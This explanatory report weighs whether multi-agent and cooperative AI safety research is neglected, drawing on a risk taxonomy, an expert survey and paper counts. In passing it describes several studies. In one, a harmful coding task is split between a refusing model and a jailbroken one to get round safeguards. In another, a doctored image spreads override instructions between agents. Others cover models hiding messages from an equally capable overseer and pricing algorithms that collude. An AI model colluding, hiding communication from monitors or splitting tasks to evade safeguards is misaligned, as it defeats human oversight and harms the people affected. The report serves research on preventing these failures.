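# Is Multi-Agent and Cooperative AI Safety a Neglected Research Area?

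## What is multi-agent and cooperative AI safety?

Multi-agent safety is research on the harms that arise when AI agents interact, and on how to prevent them. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with little human direction, for example by using tools, buying, negotiating or writing code. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Cooperative AI, a distinct but overlapping field, is research on helping AI systems and people find mutually beneficial arrangements and keep to them. Both fields are young. Cooperative AI has had a research agenda under that name since 2020, and a group of 44 researchers published a taxonomy of multi-agent risks in 2025.

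Most work on AI safety concerns a single system, often with a single user. Its central problem is alignment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines as ensuring that an individual AI system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. The paper argues that aligning every agent would not be enough to make a group of them safe.

### Two faithful assistants

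One low-stakes, near-term possibility that Hammond and colleagues mention is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose Anna and Ben each have such an assistant, and both want to eat out on a busy Friday. Each assistant can book one table (cooperate) or as many as it can (defect). The numbers below are invented and show how good the evening is for Anna, then for Ben.

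| | Ben's assistant holds one table | Ben's assistant grabs many |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's assistant holds one table | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna's assistant grabs many | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call a game with this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. If Ben's assistant holds one table, Anna gets 3 if hers does the same and 5 if it grabs. If Ben's assistant grabs, Anna gets 0 if hers holds back and 1 if it grabs. Grabbing is better in both cases, so her assistant doesn't need to guess what Ben's will do. (If Ben's assistant cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* to Anna and defecting is worth 4*p* + 1, which is larger for every *p*.) Ben's assistant faces the same payoffs, so both grab. Each user gets 1 instead of 3, and their combined total falls from 6 to 2.

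Neither assistant malfunctioned or disobeyed. Some writers use "alignment" in a broader sense that would require each assistant to care about the other diner too. But if one assistant holds back and the other does not, the first assistant's user gets 0 instead of 1, which gives users a reason to prefer the less considerate product.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways out of the prisoner's dilemma in general. One is repetition. Suppose the assistants meet every week, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Defecting now gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later week, so it brings no net gain as long as the chance of another week is at least one half. Another is a conditional commitment. If Anna's assistant can credibly promise to hold one table if and only if Ben's does, then Ben's assistant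 gets 3 points if it holds one table and 1 if it doesn't. An institution can also change the payoffs by charging more than 2 points for grabbing tables, which makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. These solutions change the relation between the assistants or the rules around them, but don't make either assistant more faithful to its user.

Systems that are safe alone can also be unsafe together for reasons other than incentives. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues split a malicious programming task between two language models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. Single models produced the vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken version of Llama 2 70B, working on separate pieces, produced it 43% of the time. Because jailbreaking had bypassed the Llama model's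 safeguards, only its lack of skill made it harmless alone. Testing either model alone would still have missed what the pair could do.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort such cases by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. This gives three failure modes.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving conventions, under which cars move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers deliberately created this conflict, so the results don't estimate how often it would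 happen on real roads, but each model was following a convention that works well among drivers who share it.

Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech. When agents' interests partly agree and partly diverge, any outcome counts as conflict if one agent could do better without another doing worse. Anna and Ben's spoiled Friday is a conflict in this sense, and so is a war. In the GovSim benchmark, language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

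Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations shared a local market, adoption raised margins by 28%, and Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted in ways that kept prices high at drivers' expense. Pricing software can collude without being told to, because it can learn by trial and error that not undercutting a rival is profitable.

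Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse as systems become more capable, because these failures stem from what the agents are trying to achieve.

The taxonomy also includes seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can cause these failures and depend little on the agents' exact incentives. The cases below all come from Hammond and colleagues.

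- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, and may gain by hiding or distorting it. A trading agent that researchers trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the market.
- Network effects: small changes or faults spread through a web of connected agents. When GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles over and over in different styles, the share of factual questions it could still answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
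- Selection pressures: training and competition favour some kinds of behaviour over others. Vallinder and Hughes let successful strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next, and found that groups of Claude models kept cooperating at rates of around 80–90%, while groups of GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can enter a feedback loop. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, in a crash that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause, according to later studies, but did make worse.
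- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves miss out on good bargains, and agents that can may bind themselves to something terrible. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was there to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.
- Emergent agency: a group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has. Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might, in combination, design dangerous new compounds.
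- Multi-agent security: networks of agents need protection against attacks that arise or spread through their interaction. Gu and colleagues showed how a single doctored image could pass instructions for overriding safeguards from agent to agent through a network of up to a million.

The evidence behind this list is uneven. The stock market crash and the Soviet launch system involve no modern AI, the German pricing algorithms were simple by today's standards, and the cases with language models come from experiments. Emergent agency is the only factor without a case study, and the researchers say they know of no example among advanced AI agents. They also stress that the seven factors overlap and are not exhaustive. Hammond wrote in *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement of the taxonomy, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, though this was before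 the 2026 incidents involving many agents at once. So in early 2025 the case for the field was mainly a forecast, backed by analogies and small demonstrations.

### Where the field came from

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and his co-authors, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, was prepared for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2020. It criticized AI research for concentrating on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. AI's famous victories in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft all came in such games, but they are a small share of possible games. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest.

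Dafoe and colleagues also tried to measure the tilt toward games of pure conflict, using keywords as a rough guide to what kind of game a paper studied. They found that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their citations of multi-agent work to such games, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. This is a real difference in emphasis, but it doesn't show that nobody was studying cooperation, since even at the top of the range 85% of those citations went to something else.

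"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes decades of existing work on multi-agent systems, on negotiation, auctions and norms, and on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents are trained by trial and error in an environment where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The paper proposes bringing these research communities together around a common vocabulary and aim, in the hope that they would learn more by talking to one another. Its agenda covers four things that make cooperation possible. Agents need to understand each other's beliefs and preferences, to communicate, and to make commitments that others can rely on, and they need institutions, from informal norms to legal systems, that sustain cooperation.

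The agenda also distinguishes cooperative AI from alignment. Alignment is a "vertical" problem, in which a human principal has the right to decide and the machine should follow. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, in which two or more principals all have a claim to be taken into account and the difficulties are bargaining, trust and credible promises. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given, so it has little to offer if an assistant is secretly working against its user.

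*Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021), a commentary in *Nature*, brought the argument to a wider audience in May 2021. It said that AI research had long been steeped in "a kind of methodological individualism", and it announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to support research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. The charity's start-up commitment of $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. An early version of the foundation's website names Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Ruairi Donnelly and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as prospective trustees. The foundation later published the 2025 taxonomy as its first technical report, with its research director as lead author. The field's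 main definitions therefore come from people with a stake in its growth. This doesn't make the definitions wrong, but it is a reason to check claims about neglect against other sources.

### What belongs to the field

Cooperative AI and multi-agent safety overlap considerably. For example, research on how two negotiating agents could verify each other's promises belongs to both. But a tool that helps two human neighbours settle a dispute is cooperative AI that doesn't involve interacting AI agents, while a method for detecting collusion between pricing algorithms is multi-agent safety that aims to prevent a kind of cooperation. Hammond and colleagues say their attention to collusion and the mechanisms of failure distinguishes their work from earlier cooperative AI agendas. The difference is in emphasis, because Dafoe and colleagues had already listed exclusion and collusion among the possible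 downsides of their programme.

It also matters whose agents they are. Ten agents that a company sets to work on one piece of software are a team with a single principal, the company. In a multi-principal system, the interacting agents act for different principals, as Anna's and Ben's assistants do. Teams mostly face miscoordination, and their owner has both the ability and the incentive to redesign or retrain every agent. No one is in that position in a multi-principal system. Hammond and colleagues point out that a remedy requiring all agents to use the same learning algorithm, or to accept new objectives, is unlikely to help if self-interested companies build the agents independently.

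Some strategic problems remain even when all the AI systems have one owner. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI in check use one AI system to oversee another, and they fail if the two collude. Motwani and colleagues had language models try to pass hidden messages while monitored by an equally capable overseer, and GPT-4 did so undetected 26% of the time. Because the models were told to try, this measures their ability, not how often they would do it unprompted.

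How large the field looks depends on these borders. A narrow count includes only work explicitly presented as multi-agent safety or cooperative AI. A broad count adds work under other names if it studies learning or language-model agents, a harm caused by their interaction, and a way to measure or reduce that harm. An economics paper that measures how much reinforcement-learning algorithms raise prices by colluding would count, even if it never uses the word "safety". A paper on teaching agents to play hide-and-seek better would not, although it is multi-agent research.

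"Neglected" means receiving little work or money by some standard, which is usually left unstated. In absolute terms, an area is neglected if hardly anyone works on it, which can be settled by counting papers, people and grants. Relative to other safety research, it is neglected if its share is small, which may be true of an area with hundreds of papers if the rest of the field has many thousands. Relative to the size of the risk, it is neglected if it receives less effort than the likelihood and severity of the harm would justify, and judging that requires an estimate of the risk as well as a count. Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", and attribute the lack of attention to the rarity of multi-agent systems at the time and to the many unsolved problems with even a single agent. Someone who thinks the single-agent problems should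 come first could accept that explanation, agree that multi-agent work has a small share of safety research, and still deny that the share is too small.

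## Who says the area is neglected, and do other specialists agree?

Most of the people who call multi-agent safety neglected work on it or fund it. Their claims are specific enough to check, and a 2025 survey gives some idea of whether a wider group of specialists agrees.

### The claims and who makes them

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues called multi-agent risks "underappreciated and understudied", arguing that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" even though they will soon interact. They also thought it inconsistent for the safety field to concentrate on single systems when a growing number of its proposals for making AI safer involve several, such as models that debate each other. Their taxonomy has 44 authors, but they note that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so the number doesn't show that all 44 share this view. Four months later, the organisers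 of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025) seminar series wrote of "significant and under-appreciated risks" on the page for the first seminar.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, make a similar complaint about research on protecting networks of agents from attack. They call the problems "understudied" and the research "fragmented across disparate fields", and they name seven of these fields, including game theory and cybersecurity. The wording comes from a revised version that cites papers from 2026, so they evidently still held this view about a year later. They also say they are looking ahead to threats "not yet widely observed in practice", which may be one reason few people study them.

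On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a $10 million call for proposals together with the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. In the announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company wrote that "most safety evaluations analyze models in isolation". It described multi-agent safety as "a new area of research" that needs an "immediate, large-scale expansion", but acknowledged that foundational frameworks already exist.

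These sources are not independent of each other. Schroeder de Witt and three of his co-authors also worked on the 2025 taxonomy. The Cooperative AI Foundation published that taxonomy and is one of the funders of the 2026 call. Google DeepMind leads the call and employs several of the taxonomy's authors. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are also trying to establish multi-agent security as a new field, which gives them a reason to find the existing work inadequate. The funders' judgment perhaps deserves a little more weight, because they would waste their own money if they were wrong about the need. But Google DeepMind also builds AI agents, and it would benefit if outside researchers worked out how to make them interact safely.

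"Neglected" bundles together at least five claims that people can check separately.

- Few people study the subject. This is the plain meaning of "understudied", and a count of papers can test it.
- The subject gets little money. The bluntest version comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, who list environments for testing groups of agents among the things that are "undercapitalized relative to risk". Grant totals can show whether the sums are small, but not whether they are too small for the risk.
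- Developers don't test agents together. Hammond and colleagues put this without qualification, while the funders said "most". One published test of interacting agents would refute the unqualified version. The weaker version needs a look across the evaluations that companies and government institutes actually run.
- Companies have weak reasons to do the work. Andrew Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a blog post from 2020, gave an argument for something close to this. Companies will pay to make their systems robust, he wrote, because they can't sell products that break. But courts find it easier to punish a harm with one responsible party than a harm that several parties cause between them. He therefore expected research on preventing AI's side effects to stay neglected.
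- The work exists but is scattered. If this is true, a broad count should come out much larger than a narrow one.

The first and last of these are in tension. The more relevant work there is in game theory, economics and computer security, the harder it is to argue that the subject is new or that hardly anyone has studied it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues hold both views by arguing that each discipline "addresses only a fragment" of the problem. The dispute is therefore partly about how much this partial work should count.

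### A survey of 53 specialists

O'Brien and colleagues carried out their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They describe it as the first to rank technical research on AI reliability and security by expert judgment. They say earlier surveys asked about governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety.

The survey covered 105 research areas, grouped into 20 categories. Its organizers invited 515 researchers, mostly people whose papers they had picked as good examples of each area. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 people replied. Each chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas inside, skipping any they didn't know well. This produced 546 assessments, or 5.2 per area on average. About half of those who described their background worked in academia, and only one worked mainly for a government.

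For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

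O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked 76 areas, leaving out 29 that had two or fewer ratings on either question.

Nine of the ranked areas concern interacting agents or cooperation. Six are in the category "multi-agent interactions" and three are in "cooperative AI and mechanism design". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested parties produce a good outcome. The number of raters is in brackets.

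| Research area | Rank of 76 | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-agent interactions* | | | | |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
| Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 16 | 17.00 | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) |
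| Detecting and preventing collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 17 | 16.83 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) |
| Network effects and destabilizing dynamics | 18 | 16.61 | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) |
| *Cooperative AI and mechanism design* | | | | |
| Peer incentivisation and automated mechanism design | 56 | 11.25 | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) |
| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 57 | 11.20 | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) |
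| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 9.80 | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) |

In IAPS's *Expert Survey*, all six areas in the "multi-agent interactions" category ranked in the top quarter. The highest-ranked of the six covers ways to measure how cooperative agents are, how well they resist coercion, and what dangerous things they can do as a group. IAPS calls multi-agent systems "a critical priority" in its online summary of the survey.

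The summary doesn't mention the cooperative AI areas, which came in the bottom third. Their importance scores are around 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the average rater neither agreed nor disagreed that solving these problems would do much to prevent severe harm. Yet these areas contain many of the proposed remedies for multi-agent risks, which the specialists who rated them thought serious. "Peer incentivisation", for example, covers ways for agents to reward each other for cooperating, make contracts and enforce norms, which is the kind of thing that would stop Anna's and Ben's assistants from taking every table in town.

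The gap may have several causes. Different people may have given the two sets of scores. Respondents generally preferred evaluation and monitoring to theory, and nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, which would favor "metrics and evaluations" over mechanism design. The area descriptions also differ in tone, since those for multi-agent interactions mention collusion and attacks, while those for cooperative AI mostly mention teamwork and fair outcomes. Whatever the cause, the survey supports the claim that multi-agent *safety* deserves attention much more strongly than it supports the same claim about cooperative AI.

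### How much weight the ranking can bear

O'Brien and colleagues' text and tables disagree in places. The discussion gives the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.14, but the tables give 4.00, which must be right because six people choosing whole numbers can't average 4.14. The reported response rate is 10.6%, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3%. The fifteen areas on the main list are all said to average at least 4 on both questions, but "safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions", in 11th place, scored 3.86 for tractability, and the area in 12th place scored 3.50. Applying the rule strictly would replace both with two others, including the area on transparency and communication protocols, and the list would still contain three multi-agent areas.

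O'Brien and colleagues slightly overstate how unusual the field's result is. They write that only one other category, evaluations for specific domains such as biological weapons or hacking, got all of its areas into the top 30. Their full results show that the "science of AI evaluation" category did too, with five areas ranked between 6th and 25th, each with 14 to 16 raters. One of the four domain-specific areas had too few ratings to be ranked. The discussion also presents the top 30 as 30 out of 105 areas, but only 76 had enough ratings to be ranked. Those left out include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and nobody knows where they would have placed.

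The exact ranks mean very little, more because of the small number of raters than because of the slips. For example, "multi-agent metrics and evaluations" ranked 7th. Its seven raters gave it 31 points in total for importance and 29 for tractability, so its promise score is 31/7 × 29/7, or 18.35. At least three of them must have given it a 5 for importance, since the total could not otherwise reach 31. If one of those raters had given it a neutral 3 instead, its score would have been 29/7 × 29/7, or 17.16, and it would have ranked 14th of the fifteen areas on the main list.

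The broader finding is more robust, because each of the six multi-agent areas would still have finished in the top 30 if a single rater had scored it two points lower on either question. Six or seven raters is also more than several of the highest-ranked areas had. The top-ranked area, forecasting what new abilities larger models will have, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

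But the scores for the six areas aren't independent. Anyone who chose the multi-agent category saw all six, and none has more than seven raters, so much the same few people probably rated them all. If those people were more generous than other respondents, all six areas would rise together. If they were half a point too generous on both questions, correcting for this would leave only two of the six in the top 30, in 28th and 29th place.

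The ratings may be generous, because respondents rated the fields they knew, and people tend to work on what they think is important. The recruitment method adds to this concern because it would have put Sumeet Motwani and Vincent Conitzer on the invitation list. Both contributed to the 2025 taxonomy, and both are lead authors on papers that O'Brien and colleagues use as examples of work on multi-agent interactions. The survey was anonymous, so no one can tell whether either of them replied, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research.

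Loyalty to one's own field can't fully explain the ratings. The people who chose cooperative AI also rated their own field, and they gave it middling marks. Specialists in the theory of deep learning rated one of their areas even lower, with an average importance of 2. The multi-agent raters also agreed with one another unusually closely. For multi-agent security, the published average and variance are possible only if four of the seven raters strongly agreed that the area was important and the other three agreed.

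We can't really tell from the survey whether other specialists agree that multi-agent risks deserve more attention, because a researcher in interpretability or cybersecurity who thought multi-agent work was a distraction would most likely have skipped the category. Finding out would require asking the same people to compare areas inside and outside their own specialism. The survey results slightly conflict with the claim that these risks are "underappreciated", since the specialists who rated them placed them high while Hammond and colleagues were publishing their taxonomy. The claim could still be true of companies, funders or the rest of the safety field, because this handful of raters can't represent any of those groups.

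O'Brien and colleagues also never asked whether an area was neglected, how many people work on it, or how much money it already receives. When they call multi-agent testbeds "undercapitalized relative to risk", that is their own judgment. Their closest evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities volunteered that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle, but that remark concerns a much wider group of areas.

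The tractability question comes closest to measuring neglect, because it is about what *extra* money would achieve. An area with more funding than it can use should score badly. All six multi-agent areas scored 3.8 or higher, which suggests that the raters saw useful work going undone. This doesn't show that the area is more neglected than others, because young fields often have easy problems left to solve, and several kinds of evaluation research that companies and government institutes already work on scored just as well or better.

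### One researcher's scores for neglect

Critch did score neglect in a 2020 post, but the scores are his alone. He described them as entirely subjective and made with "essentially zero deference to the judgement of other researchers". He rated ten established research areas on how much each would help "existential safety", by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. By neglect he meant how far an area's technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary, regardless of the "buzz" around it. Six of the ten areas are below, all scored out of 10.

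| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning intelligible to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
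| Computational social choice | Turning many people's preferences into a group decision | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents that affect one another | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Working out what people want from what they do | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch wrote that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complexity of what multi-agent systems can do, and from people underestimating it. He also thought that aligning individual systems with individual users would not be enough to keep humanity safe. Yet he rated five of the ten areas as more neglected than multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) in 2020, and he expected MARL's neglect to fall to zero by 2030. He said the field had already "picked up a lot" and thought it would keep growing, because agents that train against one another give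 each other new challenges, which helps make AI more capable.

These views fit together because he gave MARL a low score for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which could endanger people. He thought the most useful projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate even when they compete, because fewer conflicts between AI systems would mean less collateral damage to humans. Even these projects carried a risk, since machines that cooperate very well with one another might gradually leave people out. He also doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded" unless arguments like his changed its direction. He therefore thought MARL could attract all the researchers it needed while its safety questions remained neglected.

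The claims of 2025 and 2026 are compatible with that forecast. Hammond and colleagues and the funders say that too few people study the harms that arise when agents interact, which can be true however many people train agents to play games together. But these claims don't confirm the forecast, because Critch's final date is still years away and only publication counts could show whether MARL grew as he expected. His scores are mainly a reason not to use the size of MARL, whether large or small, to measure how much attention multi-agent safety gets.

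Whether an area counts as neglected depends a lot on the definition. Critch gave research on how people and robots interact a neglect score of 4 for 2020 because he wanted far more AI researchers to move into it, but said he would have given it about a 3 based on the field's absolute size. He measured progress against need, so an area could grow quickly and still be neglected. For example, he expected computational social choice to become more popular during the 2020s, but lowered its score by only one point because he thought the need for it would grow too. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning in 2026, when it justified its call for proposals by saying that the complexity of agents' interactions was "outpacing existing safety models".

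Critch and the survey respondents disagree most about the cooperative side of the field. Critch gave computational social choice, in which he included mechanism design, 7 out of 10 for helpfulness, the third-highest score on his list. In the survey, the area that covers social choice theory and incentive design scored 2.8 out of 5 for importance and ranked 64th of 76. They were answering somewhat different questions. Critch was considering the rules society would need 10 to 30 years ahead, once many people and institutions had powerful AI systems that did what they wanted, while the respondents were judging how much the research would reduce large-scale deaths and economic damage. Ratings from five people and the opinion of one aren't enough to determine who is right. A low level of effort on cooperative mechanisms may be reasonable if the respondents are right, but if Critch is right, it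 neglects one of the areas where technical research could help most.

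## How many safety papers are about interacting agents?

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into eleven kinds of safety research and put none of them under multi-agent safety. The three worked at IAPS, the institute behind the expert survey. Their count is now two years old and depends heavily on how they searched for papers.

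### How such a count works

A count of this kind takes four steps, and multi-agent work can go missing at each one.

1. The researchers choose where to look. Delaney and colleagues looked at the three companies' websites and on arXiv, a server where machine-learning researchers post papers, often before formal publication. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, relied mainly on a research database called OpenAlex and kept papers with an author at one of five AI companies or six American universities. An economist in Germany who measures collusion between pricing algorithms will probably be in neither count.
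2. They choose search terms. Strauss and colleagues required a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract of the OpenAlex papers, so a study of reinforcement-learning agents that mentions none of these drops out. They then looked for at least one of 23 safety words, which include "risk", "evaluation" and "trust" but not "cooperation", "collusion" or "multi-agent". This step can even settle the result in advance. For CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a 2022 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, the researchers searched only for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, so multi-agent safety had no category to appear in.
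3. They decide which results to keep, usually from the title and abstract. A paper on whether agents can share a fishing lake is relevant to safety, but its abstract may mention only cooperation and sustainability. Rules about authorship matter too. Unless a company had published a paper on its own website, Delaney and colleagues counted it only if the first author worked there, which excludes a study led from a university even if every other author is at DeepMind.
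4. They give each paper one label. Delaney and colleagues treated debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, as a way of improving human feedback, and defences against attacks by other AI systems as robustness. Both involve interacting AI systems, so another researcher might reasonably file some of these papers under multi-agent safety.

Losses compound at each step. If a multi-agent paper has an 80% chance of being kept at each step and an interpretability paper has a 90% chance (both numbers are invented), then after four steps 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the multi-agent papers are left, compared with 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the interpretability papers. Multi-agent work would then appear about three-fifths as large, relative to interpretability, as it really is. If both kinds of paper were equally likely to be lost, the totals would be too low but the ratio between them would be right.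 A critic of a low count therefore has to show that the search lost multi-agent papers more often than other papers, not just that it missed some.

Searches like these give something close to a narrow count, because they mostly find work that already presents itself as safety research. For a broad count, researchers would have to start from the harm and search economics and computer-science databases for terms like "price collusion" or "social dilemma", without requiring that a paper use the word "safety" or involve a language model. They would then check whether each paper meets the three conditions of a broad count, and let a paper carry several labels. This would take much more work, because most of the results would be irrelevant and someone would have to read enough of each to find out.

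### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues covered papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on "safe AI development", by which they meant developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They put each paper in the single category that fitted best and used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | What it covers | Papers | Share |
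|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Making better use of people's judgments in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's inner workings into human concepts | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keeping systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing them | 3 | 4% |
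| Honest AI | Getting systems to report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI that are safe by construction | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Building small examples of deception and similar faults to study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
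| Controlling untrusted AIs | Preventing harm even if a model is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the eleven categories have three papers or fewer, so the order at the bottom means little. We can roughly estimate the uncertainty by treating the 80 papers as a random sample of the companies' safety research. If the true share on multi-agent safety is *p*, the chance that none of the 80 papers concerns it is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. Finding none is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true share up to that figure. Honest AI, with three papers, had almost exactly that share. The result suggests that multi-agent safety was a small part of what these companies published, but not that it was smaller than every other category.

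Even this bound accounts only for random sampling error. Delaney and colleagues were trying to collect every relevant paper rather than a random sample, and which papers they missed wasn't random either.

They themselves said that the zero "underrepresents" what the companies were doing, and they named five publications from DeepMind or its employees as evidence. Two describe the original and second versions of Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents. The others are a review of cooperation in multi-agent learning, a paper on norms, and an overview from DeepMind's "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team. Some of the five had a first author outside DeepMind, some weren't linked on the company's website, and some had titles, like "Melting Pot 2.0", that contain no safety keyword.

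The original Melting Pot paper dates from 2021, before the period began. Adding the other four would give multi-agent safety 4 of 84 papers, or 4.8%, and move it from joint last to fifth place.

That correction would be unfair because it relaxes the rules for one category but not the other ten. The same rules also excluded papers on other subjects, and an outside check soon found some. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, Arthur Conmy checked the data for the area he knew, interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reported that about half of the company's output was missing. He listed three papers, two more that count if the category is defined broadly, and two blog posts. Delaney replied that neither of the team's searches had found the papers because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website didn't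 link to them. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add them, since adding papers for only one company would make the data inconsistent.

Adding Conmy's five papers raises the total to 89 and lowers the multi-agent share to 4.5%. Conmy checked only one subject at one company. If the search missed as many papers as it found in every other category, the full total would be 164 and the four multi-agent papers would make up 2.4%. Nobody knows whether it did, but 4.8% is the most favourable figure these data allow, and it requires special treatment of the multi-agent category.

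It is also unclear whether all four papers belong in the count. Delaney and colleagues noted that DeepMind's game theory team doesn't describe itself in terms of safety, so a narrow count would leave out the team's overview. A broad count could include Melting Pot because it measures whether learning agents cooperate, and failure to cooperate is one of the harms in question.

Conmy also thought the largest category covered almost any paper about "aligning" a model after its initial training, which would inflate its 39% share. He pointed out that the count included Anthropic's short research updates but not DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. Delaney replied that Anthropic's website listed the updates as papers and that his team had deferred to each company on what counts as one. Conmy also found two mislabelled papers. A language model had assigned those labels in a first pass, and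 Delaney said his team had since corrected them by hand.

An error in the team's own code offers a better test of the zero. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web summary of the study's first version, gives 61 papers and three empty categories. The team then found that its code had wrongly excluded relevant papers from arXiv. Fixing it added 19 papers, almost a third more, and filled one of the empty categories. Multi-agent safety stayed empty. So the zero survived a sizeable correction under the original rules, although a correction of this sort couldn't bring in papers that the rules themselves kept out. (Traces of the old version remain: the text in one place gives interpretability 17 papers, where the table has 19.)

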